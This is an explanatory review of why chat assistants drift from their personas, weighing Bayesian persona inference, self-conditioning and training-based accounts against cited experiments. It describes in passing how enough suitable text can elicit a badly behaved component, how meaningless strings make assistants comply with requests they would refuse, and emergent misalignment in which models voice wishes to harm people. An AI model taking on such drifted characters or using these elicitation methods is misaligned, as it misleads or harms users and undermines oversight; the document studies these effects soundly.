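# Why language model assistants drift from their personas: the competing explanations and the evidence

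## What needs explaining when an assistant's persona drifts?

Persona drift is an unrequested change, during a conversation, in the character shown in a chat assistant's replies. An assistant that starts out polite and neutral may pick up the user's sarcasm. One that a developer has told to talk like a pirate may return to ordinary prose after forty messages. One that normally describes itself as a computer program may begin to write about its longings. "Persona" here covers traits, tone, values and what the assistant says it is. The word does not imply that anyone is behind the replies. Researchers have proposed several explanations of drift, all based on a few facts about how language models produce text.

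### How an assistant produces a reply

Given a passage of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token and adds it to the passage, and the model predicts again. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing, a phase called pre-training, which produces a base model. *The persona selection model*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, points out that to continue a story, an interview or a forum quarrel well, a model has to predict what each speaker would write next. A base model therefore learns to simulate a great many characters.

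A base model can give rough assistance if someone writes the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and lets the model continue it. Post-training, a later phase that uses example conversations and rewards, makes this dependable by raising the probability of replies that suit one knowledgeable and helpful character, the Assistant. Anthropic compares this to choosing one member of a huge cast and putting it center stage. Post-training and the earlier training that produced the base model both adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed throughout a conversation.

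Everything else that shapes a reply comes from the context, which is all the text the model can read when it predicts the next word. In most chat products, the context starts with the developer's instructions, called the system prompt, which users usually don't see. The user's messages, the model's replies and any tool outputs follow. Each message is a turn, and a user's message and the reply to it are a round. The model draws on this text through attention, a mechanism that gives each earlier token a share of influence on the next prediction. The shares add up to one, so when one passage gains influence, others lose it.

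Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, write the whole arrangement as a function, which in words comes to this:

reply in round *t* = *f*(weights, system prompt, all earlier rounds, new user message)

A model's weights and system prompt do not change within a conversation. If its replies in round 40 express a different character from those in round 2, the difference must come from the conversation history or the latest message, apart from some randomness in how the software picks words. Explaining drift therefore means explaining why the same model gives out-of-character replies once its input has grown or changed in certain ways.

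### The default Assistant and the assigned persona

Researchers use "persona drift" for two things. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) defines the term as progressive divergence from an assigned role. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) applies it to models that move away from the personality their provider gave them. The difference matters because the two personas are located in different places.

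The default Assistant is the character a model shows when nobody has assigned it another role. Post-training built this character into the weights, so the conversation doesn't need to mention it. By contrast, an assigned persona exists as text, typically a line in the system prompt such as "You are Lestat de Lioncourt, a vampire". Without that line, only the earlier replies would indicate that the model should play a vampire.

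In February 2026, a personal agent named Paul, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, responded to an ordinary greeting by treating Paul as somebody else. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) traced this to a software fault that sent the persona instructions when a session began but left them out on every later turn, while the conversation history stayed intact. When the setup was rebuilt, the failure occurred in 37 of 40 sessions with the instructions present only at the start, and in none of 20 with them present on every turn. Putting the instructions back restored Paul in all 10 sessions where this was tried.

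Some of the affected agents returned to normal-looking conversation once the user contradicted them, but when Fraile Navarro asked 18 of these agents who was speaking, none said Paul and most said Claude. Of 17 agents whose instructions had stayed in place, 15 said Paul. The loss of the persona was strictly a bug rather than drift, because the system prompt had changed, and the evidence covers only one model and one persona. The agents also kept about 27,000 characters of system prompt from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which may have supplied part of the "Claude" identity. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to argue that a model permanently absorbs an assigned persona.

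The two kinds of drift can also run in opposite directions. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters, among them HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, through dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The models became less faithful to their characters as the dialogues went on, and more so when the user brought practical tasks than when the user interviewed the character about itself. Their answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's profile and toward the answers the same models gave with no role, which means they were drifting toward the default Assistant. Every dialogue fit within the models' context windows, so the models still had access to their instructions.

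By contrast, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found that models with no system prompt still drifted away from the default Assistant in some conversations. An explanation that works for one case may fail for the other. Fading instructions could explain why a model playing a vampire turns back into an assistant, but not why a model drifts when it had no instructions to begin with. Weak post-training might explain that second kind of drift, but it wouldn't explain why a model playing HAL 9000 returns to the default.

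### What any explanation has to cover

Five observations constrain the possible explanations:

- Assistants take on the style of the other speaker, and Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, found that ChatGPT did so more strongly than its users did in return.
- Assigned roles fade, sometimes within the eight rounds that Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested.
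- Some topics cause drift and others mostly do not: Lu and colleagues saw it in therapy-like talks and discussions of AI's nature, and little of it in help with code or writing.
- Drift can appear early, as in the long coding sessions of Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, where it was present at the first checkpoint.
- Models differ widely, from Claude Opus 5, which drifted most in the September 2026 extension of Ding and colleagues' tests, to GPT-6, which barely drifted.

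Two findings in this list are in some tension. Ding and colleagues report drift in coding sessions, where Lu and colleagues found the persona stable. But Ding's group scored the wording of replies to questions about preferences and experience, while Lu's group measured the model's internal activity.

### Two early explanations from Microsoft

Competing explanations for drift appeared almost as soon as the public encountered it. In February 2023 Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine. *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's blog post about the first week of testing, acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive or give replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft gave two reasons. Very long sessions could "confuse the model on what questions it is answering", and Bing sometimes picked up the tone of the user's questions, which could lead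 to a style Microsoft had not intended.

Microsoft presented conversation length and mirroring of the user's tone as parts of one diagnosis, but they predict different things. If length is to blame, long conversations should go wrong even when the user is courteous. If the model mirrors its user, a hostile conversation should go wrong quickly, and a courteous one might never go wrong. Microsoft published no data that could separate the two explanations. Its remedy, announced in a follow-up post, could not separate them either, because capping sessions at five turns (a turn is one question and its reply) limits both the length of the conversation and the time a user has to set a tone.

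Later research gives some support to both ideas. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that even models with no assigned persona became worse at following general instructions late in the study's task-based dialogues. This is consistent with a loss of competence over long inputs, but it does not explain why the replies would take on a different character instead of just getting worse.

The evidence for mirroring is more direct. Blevins studied real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and scored how far each speaker's use of a feature depended on the other's:

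score = P(reply has the feature, given that the message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

A score of zero means a reply is no more likely than usual to contain a type of word when the other speaker has just used it, and a positive score means it is more likely. In English, ChatGPT scored 0.213 for negating words such as "not", so its replies were about 21 percentage points more likely than usual to contain a negation when the user's message did. Users scored 0.081 when replying to ChatGPT. Averaged over all function words, such as pronouns, articles and conjunctions, the model scored 0.068 and users scored 0.035, which is about what people score with one another. The gap was wider for common nouns, with 0.442 for the model and 0.141 for users.

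The noun figure probably overstates the matching, because anyone who answers a question about a recipe will use the word "recipe". Function words are better evidence because they depend less on the subject and people match them largely without noticing. Blevins also found no consistent rise in matching from one round to the next. The model matched its user from the start, which is hard to explain by conversation length alone, although steady matching can still bring two speakers closer over time.

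The data come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) found similar matching in a range of open models, often beyond the human level. The pattern across word types was so unlike the human one that they suspect a different mechanism. Matching a user's pronouns is also very different from adopting the user's beliefs. This kind of mirroring is a regularity in the replies that itself still needs explaining.

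### The five explanations

Researchers have since developed more specific accounts of what happens between the context and the reply. This reference examines five of them:

1. Under persona inference, the model uses the conversation as evidence about which character is speaking and continues as the character that fits best.
2. Under self-conditioning, the model's own earlier replies become part of its context, so one reply that departs from the persona makes further departures more likely.
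3. Under attention dilution, the system prompt receives a smaller share of attention as text piles up after it, and its instructions lose their hold.
4. On the training-length account, post-training used mostly short exchanges and so did little to fix how the model behaves deep into a long conversation.
5. On the base-model account, post-training covered over the behavior learned in pre-training without removing it, and some conversations bring that behavior back.

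The accounts concern different parts of the function set out earlier. Persona inference and self-conditioning concern what the model draws from the conversation history, while attention dilution concerns the system prompt's weakening influence as that history grows. The training-length and base-model accounts concern what training left in the weights. Several of these accounts can therefore be true together, and some nearly require each other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* summarizes a 2025 argument by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who describes the Assistant as an underspecified fictional character whose gaps the model fills with patterns from its training data. That argument is about what the weights contain, so persona inference could still explain how a given conversation selects among those patterns. Anthropic is confident that persona selection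 is an important part of how assistants behave, but leaves open how much of their behavior it explains.

Paul's case seems to need more than one of the five explanations. Losing the system prompt made the agent vulnerable, but did not by itself determine whether it lost the persona. When a conversation rich in Paul's character came just before the first turn without instructions, Fraile Navarro saw no loss of identity in 20 sessions. When a single automated status check came before that turn instead, the agent disowned Paul in 8 of 10 sessions. The instructions were missing in both conditions, so the difference must come from the conversation history. Either persona inference or self-conditioning could explain it.

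## Does the model treat the conversation as evidence about which character it is playing?

Persona inference would explain the two outcomes in Paul's case by how much each conversation revealed about the speaker. A history full of messages in Paul's style makes Paul the likely speaker even after his instructions have disappeared. An automated status check could precede a reply from almost any agent, so the model falls back on the character that training made most probable, which for Claude Opus 4.5 is Claude. On this account, training sets the starting probability of each character, and the conversation is "evidence" only in the sense that it shifts those probabilities, which doesn't require the model to wonder who it is.

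### How each exchange changes the odds

The derivation starts from the base model. Suppose that every passage in its training text came from one of a large number of characters. The best prediction of what comes next is then an average of what each character would write, in which the more probable characters count for more:

P(reply | context) = sum over all characters *c* of P(reply | *c*, context) × P(*c* | context)

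Statisticians call such an average a mixture. The last term, P(*c* | context), is the posterior: the probability that *c* is speaking, given everything written so far. Bayes' rule breaks it into two parts:

P(*c* | context) is proportional to P(*c*) × P(context | *c*)

P(*c*) is the prior, the character's probability before the conversation begins. In a base model, it depends on how often such characters appear in the training text. Post-training shifts most of the probability onto the default Assistant. P(context | *c*) is the likelihood, the probability of this conversation if *c* were the one replying.

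Drift is easier to follow with only two candidates, the Assistant and one other character. The Bayes factor of an exchange is how many times more probable that exchange is with the other character than with the Assistant, given what came before it. Multiplying the prior odds by every Bayes factor in turn gives the posterior odds, and logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log BF₁ + log BF₂ + … + log BF_N

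An exchange that is equally probable with either character has a Bayes factor of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the exchange doesn't change the log odds, however long it is. An exchange that better suits the other character raises the log odds of that character, and one that better suits the Assistant lowers them. Persona inference therefore predicts that a long conversation should not cause drift if its content is neutral, and that a few exchanges typical of the Assistant can undo earlier drift.

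A user's messages are evidence about the Assistant's character, even though the Assistant did not write them, because speakers in the training text tend to talk with people like themselves. People who write sarcastically on a forum often get sarcastic answers, so a sarcastic message makes a sarcastic partner more probable. That would produce the kind of style matching that Blevins measured in ChatGPT. Post-training can weaken the link by supplying many examples in which a rude user gets a polite answer, which brings the Bayes factor of rudeness closer to 1. The model's own earlier replies are more direct evidence, because the character itself wrote them.

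The same calculation applies to assigned personas. A system prompt that tells the model to play a vampire acts as one very large Bayes factor in the vampire's favor. Each later exchange about a spreadsheet, if answered as any assistant would answer it, is slightly more probable under the default Assistant, and enough of these exchanges could cancel the instruction's effect. Consistent with this, Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that roles faded faster in task-based dialogues than in interviews about the character. Persona inference thus explains drift both toward and away from the default with one mechanism, which is a point in its favor.

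### Why a steady build-up can look like a sudden change

Suppose the prior odds are 10,000 to 1 for the Assistant, and each exchange is 1.5 times as probable under the other character as under the Assistant. These numbers are illustrative. The odds become even after about 23 exchanges, because ln(10,000) / ln(1.5) ≈ 22.7.

| Exchanges so far | Log odds for the other character | Probability of the other character |
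|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.21 | 0.01% |
| 10 | −5.16 | 0.6% |
| 15 | −3.13 | 4% |
| 20 | −1.10 | 25% |
| 23 | +0.12 | 53% |
| 25 | +0.93 | 72% |
| 30 | +2.95 | 95% |

The log odds rise by the same 0.405 with every exchange, but the probability hardly moves over the first ten exchanges, then climbs from 25% to 95% between the 20th and the 30th. The jump comes from converting log odds into a probability, which produces an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Somebody reading the transcript would see a long stable stretch followed by a quick collapse, and would probably look for the cause in whatever the user said in the 22nd exchange, even though in this example that exchange shifts the log odds no more than any other.

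Evidence may also count for less as it accumulates. A tenth sarcastic exchange adds little, because the previous nine already made it likely. If *N* exchanges carry only as much weight as *N* to the power 0.7, even odds require *N*^0.7 = 22.7, or about 87 exchanges. The change also takes longer, with the probability rising from 5% to 95% between roughly exchanges 50 and 129, compared with 15 and 30 without the discount.

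So a modest change in one assumption nearly quadruples how long a conversation should run before the persona gives way. Real exchanges would also vary in how much evidence they provide, and a single revealing one might outweigh twenty mild ones. Nobody can use persona inference to predict when a given assistant will drift without first measuring the prior and the Bayes factors.

### From document themes to characters

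The mathematics comes from research on in-context learning, not personas. In in-context learning, a language model is given a few worked examples of a task in its input and can often do the task on a new case, even though its weights have not changed. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an input that says Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 rates "Polish" as the most probable next word.

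Their explanation is that most documents have a hidden theme or format, which they call a latent concept. A model predicts the rest of a document better if it works out the concept from the part it already has. Pairs of names and nationalities are typical of short biographies, so the model predicts what would suit a biography.

Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for an idealized case. Their documents came from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple text generators that move between unseen states with fixed probabilities, and they assumed that the language model had learned this mixture perfectly. For each wrong concept, the proof takes the average log ratio between its likelihood and that of the right concept. If the average is negative, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially toward zero as examples are added. The average is negative when the information the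 examples carry about the concept outweighs the noise from stringing unrelated examples together. The researchers also trained networks on a small artificial dataset with this structure, and the networks learned from examples in their input. Their performance also depended on the order of the examples, which strict Bayesian updating does not obviously allow.

Applying this to characters takes an extra step, because a speaker's identity is only one of the things that can make a document coherent. Several writers had already taken that step when Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic named the idea the persona selection model in February 2026. On their account, each post-training example gives more weight to versions of the Assistant that would have given the approved reply, and less to the others. Post-training leaves a distribution over possible Assistants, not a single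 fixed character, so the conversation can favor one version over another.

The essay leaves open whether the underlying network could have goals of its own, apart from the Assistant's. A milder possibility, and a particular problem for persona inference, is that post-training might teach a model a simple switch between characters. For instance, a model trained to hold users' attention might learn to change character until one succeeds. This switching would depend on the conversation and look like drift, but the model would not be inferring who is speaking.

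Anthropic also thinks it is somewhat too strong to say that post-training only re-weights existing characters. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The continuation favored the preferred task 88% of the time and the other task 1% of the time. A pure text predictor should treat the user's coin as fair, and the base model was close to even across many variants of the test.

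Persona inference also doesn't easily explain why some meaningless strings of characters make assistants comply with requests they would normally refuse, since it is hard to see what such a string reveals about the speaker. Anthropic suggests that the string corrupts the way the network plays the Assistant, much as alcohol might affect a novelist's dialogue. If that is right, some departures from the persona have causes other than persona inference.

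### What training does to the prior and to the evidence

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, reduce the whole cast to two components, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = α × P(bad) + (1 − α) × P(good)

Here α is the weight of the bad component before any conversation, and β measures how distinguishable the two components are. Each sentence typical of the bad component adds, on average, a log Bayes factor of at least β in that component's favor. The amount of such text needed to bring out the bad component grows with log(1/α) divided by β. The worked example used the same division, with log(1/α) about 9.21 and β equal to 0.405.

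Because the formula uses a logarithm, making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9 to the top of that fraction, or about 17 more exchanges in the worked example. Wolf and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no α above zero is small enough to rule out bad behavior completely. A system prompt that encourages good behavior increases the amount of text needed to elicit bad behavior in proportion to the prompt's length, and the model's own well-behaved replies increase it further.

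These results are about what text exists, and they don't show that ordinary users will ever write it. Describing a model as a mixture also does not establish that it contains two characters. As Wolf and colleagues acknowledge, one can split any distribution of text into a better-behaved and a worse-behaved part, for example by sorting the training sources into two piles. The theory's substantive assumption is that the two parts remain distinguishable as the text goes on.

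Wolf and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgments of replies supply the reward, may lower α while raising β. They estimated that β was about five times larger for a Llama 2 chat model that had gone through RLHF than for a pre-trained model. These estimates are rough because nobody can extract the true components from a model, so they used separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins.

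If the conjecture holds, post-training makes bad behavior rarer but also makes each sign of it count for more, perhaps because an out-of-character line stands out more against a uniform Assistant. These two effects can cancel out. If β rises fivefold, the tipping point moves closer unless log(1/α) also rises fivefold, as it would if the prior α fell from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. A heavily trained assistant might then seem stable for a long time before changing abruptly.

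In a two-part mixture, if the other character has a probability of 25%, roughly one reply in four should come from that character and the rest from the Assistant, rather than every reply being a quarter out of character. Wolf and colleagues did see two types of reply from the Llama 2 chat model, some showing the unwanted behavior and some in which the model tried to avoid it. If an assistant's tone changes gradually, the account needs intermediate characters, such as a slightly sardonic assistant. Pre-training text surely contains enough material for such characters, but being able to add them also makes the account harder to refute.

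### Testing the sum on real models

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted an equation of this kind to the post-trained versions of three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B). They used questionnaires for five personas that such models rarely show by default, including narcissism and a belief that life has no meaning. Each questionnaire has 1,000 yes-or-no items that ask whether the model would make a given statement. The researchers placed up to 128 items in the context as chat exchanges, already answered as the persona would answer. They then recorded the probability that the model gave the persona's answer to a new item.

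That probability followed the expected S-shape, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then leveling off. The discount on repeated evidence was necessary for the fit because the effect of the examples grew more slowly than their number.

The researchers also changed the models from the inside, with a method called activation steering. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. Bigelow and colleagues compared the average activations on two contrasting sets of inputs and took the difference between them as a direction. They then added a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model answered. If a persona corresponds to a direction, such a push should add a fixed amount to its log odds no matter what the context contains, which is just what a different prior would do. Their full equation, in simplified notation, is:

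log posterior odds = *b* + *g* × *N*^*k* + *a* × *m*

Here *b* is the log prior odds, *N* is the number of examples, *g* is the weight of the evidence, *k* is the discount (0.7 in the example above), *m* is the steering strength, and *a* is the effect per unit of steering. The equation predicts that steering toward a persona shifts the curve to the left without changing its shape, so that fewer examples are enough, and that steering away shifts it to the right. Both shifts occurred. At steering strengths left out of the fitting, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the models' actual probabilities. The equation also predicted the number of examples at which the persona became more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

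Those correlations are high, but they cover a narrow range of cases. Bigelow and colleagues tested their equation on held-out steering strengths, so the correlations do not show that it would work for a new persona or another model. They also fitted averages over many contexts, not individual answers. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in some models, such as Microsoft's phi-4-mini. The pattern no longer held when the steering was too strong.

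The steering result is still the most informative part of the study. Many explanations could account for the curve for the examples alone, so a good fit is weak evidence for any one of them. There was less reason to expect that the effects of changing the activations and changing the text would add up on the same scale.

### When one trait brings others with it

Persona inference makes a prediction that simple imitation does not. The probability that the next reply shows some trait *T* is:

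P(*T* | context) = sum over all characters *c* of P(*T* | *c*) × P(*c* | context)

If persona inference is right, a model can become more likely to show a trait that never appeared in the conversation, provided that the characters the conversation favors usually have it. A model that only copied what it had seen would reproduce the displayed trait without changing its other traits. Under persona inference, traits should instead appear together, in the combinations found in people and fictional characters.

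The clearest examples so far of traits changing together come from training. Anthropic's essay describes a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and afterwards stated that the United States has 38 states, as though it were writing in the 19th century. Other models learned to write insecure code and then expressed a wish to harm people, which is known as emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment largely disappears if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code. Anthropic's explanation fits the arithmetic of Bayes factors well. A malicious programmer is much more likely than a helpful one to add security holes that nobody requested. If the user asks for them, both programmers would write them, so the Bayes factor falls to about 1 and the example is no longer evidence about which character is writing.

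Drift happens with the weights fixed, so the relevant evidence comes from cases where the examples appear only in the context, and that evidence is more limited. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) examines whether narrow examples of bad behavior in the context change a model's answers to harmless questions on unrelated subjects, an effect it credits Afonin and colleagues with finding. It argues that bad content alone does not account for the effect, and that it also matters whether the context presents the content as something to continue. A worked example sets a pattern to continue, whereas a document may only need checking, and an earlier assistant turn implies that the model itself has already behaved that way.

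Judging the assistant's character by how likely the conversation is under each candidate would lead to the same distinctions. A harmful document that a user pastes in for review is about as likely with a well-behaved assistant as with a bad one, but a harmful answer in the assistant's own turn is more likely with a bad one.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* also reports a rival explanation, in which the model's safety training conflicts with its tendency to follow the context. Instructions to prioritize the context made the effect stronger, which supports this explanation. The result is also compatible with persona inference, because such an instruction could itself make an obliging or reckless character more probable. But it shows that persona inference is not the only possible explanation for a shift in unrelated answers. A better test is whether traits shift in the combinations we would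 expect from characters in the training text, as with the bird names and the 38 states.

Two findings about models' internals make such bundles more plausible. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports an attempt to read personality from a model's activations while it processed quoted lines from 256 fictional characters. The lines contained almost no explicit trait words. The resulting profiles had a median correlation with the characters' known profiles of 0.40 on the 195 best-defined traits and 0.33 on all 385. A model's activations therefore carry some information about who is speaking, based on how that person speaks. The finding does not show that this information changes the model's replies.

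The other finding, which Anthropic cites from Chen and colleagues (2025), is more closely tied to behavior. They found directions in activation space for traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Training data, system prompts and examples in the context could all move a model along the same directions, and pushing along them changed the model's behavior. We would expect this if training and conversation both act on a shared set of characters. Anthropic cautions, however, that the parts of a network that date from pre-training may be easier to interpret than the parts that post-training added, in which case researchers would find signs of persona selection more often than they should.

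### A good fit does not prove inference

An S-shaped curve is weak evidence that a model performs anything like Bayesian inference. Language models turn internal scores into probabilities with a function that is S-shaped when there are two options. Any process that raises the matching answer's score by a steady amount per example will therefore produce the same curve, even if it only copies patterns.

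The persona's answer is "yes" to half of the items in a questionnaire and "no" to the other half, so a model can't succeed by repeating the most common answer. It has to use the meaning of the new statement. But all the items concern the same persona, so a model can succeed without any shift in unrelated traits.

Questionnaires are also a poor model of conversations. Every example in the context supports the same persona, whereas a real user mixes revealing remarks with unrelated requests. The experiment also measures a single word rather than a paragraph with a tone. And because the researchers put the persona's answers in the assistant's turns, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the user's messages from the effect of the replies attributed to the model. The S-curves show that the equation can describe a change of persona under controlled conditions, but it is still an assumption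 that it describes drift in a long chat.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) raises a more fundamental objection. It tests for the martingale property, which any Bayesian predictor must satisfy when the order of the data doesn't matter. For example, in a drug trial with 100 patients, a predictor might see results for the first 50 and estimate the chance that patient 51 recovers. It could then simulate results for patients 51 to 99 from its own predictions and estimate the chance that patient 100 recovers. Any one set of simulated results may raise or lower this second estimate, but its average over many sets must equal the first estimate, because simulated results contain no new information.

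Falck and colleagues ran the test on Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. Given 50 simulated coin flips in the context, most models passed when they generated 25 more, but failures became more common when they generated 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. On invented patient records written in ordinary language, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both departed from Bayesian behavior. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They also suggested that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, might explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 on the coin flips. That would weaken the case for persona inference, since the assistants that drift are all post-trained.

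Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models are not exact Bayesian predictors and measure the size of the errors. After 256 observations, two Qwen2.5 models lost between 0.011 and 0.039 bits per prediction compared with the ideal Bayesian answer, which is small given that a fair coin flip carries one bit. Their predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ideal than to a simple count of past frequencies. The difference was largest with few examples, because a simple count gives zero probability to anything that has not yet occurred, while the models gave it some probability. Chlon and colleagues say that this does not make the models literal Bayesian reasoners.

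Their reply leaves persona inference defensible as an approximation, which is probably all its supporters need. Bigelow and colleagues view their own fits to averages similarly, comparing them to findings that people's individual judgments can be erratic while the average of many judgments is close to optimal. Still, both sides tested the idea on coin flips and other artificial data, and neither measured beliefs about a character. An error that barely affects a single prediction could also matter over a long conversation if it is always in the same direction.

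An apology means something different after an insult than before it, so it isn't irrational for a model to respond to the order of messages. This limits what the martingale tests can show about personas, but it does not remove the requirement completely. When an exact Bayesian predictor writes a reply, the probability it assigns to a character must be the same afterward, on average, as it was before, provided that the software picks words with exactly the probabilities the model assigns. Some replies would raise that probability and others would lower it, and the changes would balance. A user's messages could still push the probability in one direction, because the user knows things the model does not. But if a model's own replies consistently carry it away from its persona while the user stays neutral, exact persona inference cannot explain the drift.

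## Do the model's own earlier replies cause further drift?

Self-conditioning could explain drift that exact persona inference cannot, because a model's own replies can push it steadily in one direction. Once an assistant has made a sarcastic remark, it is continuing a transcript in which the assistant is sarcastic. That makes a second sarcastic remark a little more likely, and the second makes a third more likely still.

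Self-conditioning can occur without the model inferring a persona from its earlier replies. A tendency to continue patterns in those replies would be enough, just as several rhyming lines make another rhyme likely. Unlike persona inference, this copying would not explain why other traits change too.

### When the loop steadies a persona and when it undoes it

Suppose the first reply in a conversation has a 1.8% chance of being off-persona, which corresponds to log odds of −4. Each off-persona reply then adds 1 to the log odds for the next reply, and each on-persona reply subtracts 0.2. On-persona replies count for less because many are routine answers that almost any character might give. With these illustrative numbers:

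log odds of an off-persona reply = −4 + (off-persona replies so far) − 0.2 × (on-persona replies so far)

| Off-persona replies in a row | Chance that the next is off-persona, in a new conversation | The same, after ten on-persona replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 12% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 27% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 50% | 12% |
| 5 | 73% | 27% |

Two conversations with the same opening can therefore become very different because of a chance slip near the start of one. But in most conversations the first reply is on-persona, which makes the second more likely to be on-persona too, so the average chance of an off-persona second reply falls to about 1.5%. In this example, the loop makes most conversations steadier and a few much worse. For an assistant to drift regularly, something else has to cause the early slips, or each slip has to affect later replies far more than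 it does here.

Paul's case may be an example of the steadying effect, since a history rich in his character preserved the persona without his instructions. But that history also included the user's messages, so Paul's own replies may not be the only cause. Practical questions are an obvious source of early slips in assigned roles. When a model playing a vampire answers a spreadsheet question in plain prose, it adds an out-of-character example to the conversation history, and each further practical answer adds another. This would help explain why Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw roles fade faster in task-based dialogues.

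Drift could also come from the user's messages. Editing the model's earlier replies while leaving the user's messages alone would test this, because self-conditioning predicts that the persona of the next reply will change, whereas it should stay the same if only the user's messages matter. Ordinary transcripts can't separate the two causes, because a sarcastic reply may provoke the user into more sarcasm. Lu and colleagues found that drift depends on the kind of conversation, which suggests that the user matters, but therapy-like talks may also produce more of the early slips that lead to further drift. Conversations between two models can't separate the causes either, because each model's replies are also the other's user messages.

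### Planted mistakes in a running sum

The best-known experiment on self-conditioning, from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), tested models on arithmetic. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn, the user named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and state the new total. The experiment used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first.

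All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. This could happen even if earlier mistakes did not cause later ones. If a model is right with probability *p* on every turn, its chance of *t* correct turns in a row is *p* to the power *t*, so a constant accuracy of 95.5% gives a 50% chance of 15 correct turns.

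Sinha and colleagues therefore also scored each turn separately. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy still fell as the turns went by, so the models were getting worse at the individual step.

The cause could have been the growing length of the context or the errors in it. To separate these, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, in the same format, and chose what share would be wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which they attribute to length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they raised the share of wrong answers. The length was the same in each case, so the further drop must come from the content of the answers.

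Larger models stayed more accurate over many turns. Given a correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, had almost perfect accuracy at turn 100. But they still became less accurate when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues conclude that greater size doesn't reduce self-conditioning, and in one figure caption they claim that it increases the effect. They suggest that a larger model is better at producing the most likely continuation of its context, which may be another wrong answer after a series of wrong answers.

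Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were about as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Asking other models to reason step by step did not have the same effect, and asking models to check their earlier totals gave mixed results. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the trained models' results. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to pursue a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. The software also deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, which may reduce the influence of the history. When reasoning, the models did not refer to their earlier answers, and they didn't need to, because the user's messages contained everything required to recalculate the total.

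An assistant might be able to ignore its earlier replies in the same way and go back to its system prompt or to the character it learned in post-training. If so, reasoning models should drift less. But Ding and colleagues found that whether a model reasons does not by itself predict how far it drifts, though their 23 models were reading a transcript that another model had written.

The researchers also limited Gemma3 12B's history to the most recent turns. The fewer turns it could see, the longer it kept up the task. Self-conditioning predicts this, but shortening the history removes text as well as mistakes, so the result cannot separate the two causes as the planted errors did. The method also suits this particular task, because the model needs only the last total and a new word to work out the next total. An assistant with so short a history would lose what the user had told it earlier.

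The experiment measures task errors, not persona. Sinha and colleagues describe the change as drift "toward a personality that makes errors", but the model could also score lower on addition simply by copying a faulty pattern. To look for the effect outside the laboratory task, they read annotated failures of AI agents in three test suites and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. Because nobody edited those agents' histories, the percentages don't establish how often self-conditioning caused the failures.

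### A wrong count that persists without spreading

A mistake can also remain in a conversation without making the model more error-prone. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of up to 400 records, one per message, without reasoning first. For each record, the model had to write a running count of the records and a few other fields, and flag duplicates. Without intervention, it made no counting errors in 20 runs of 400 steps, or in another 20 on a different machine.

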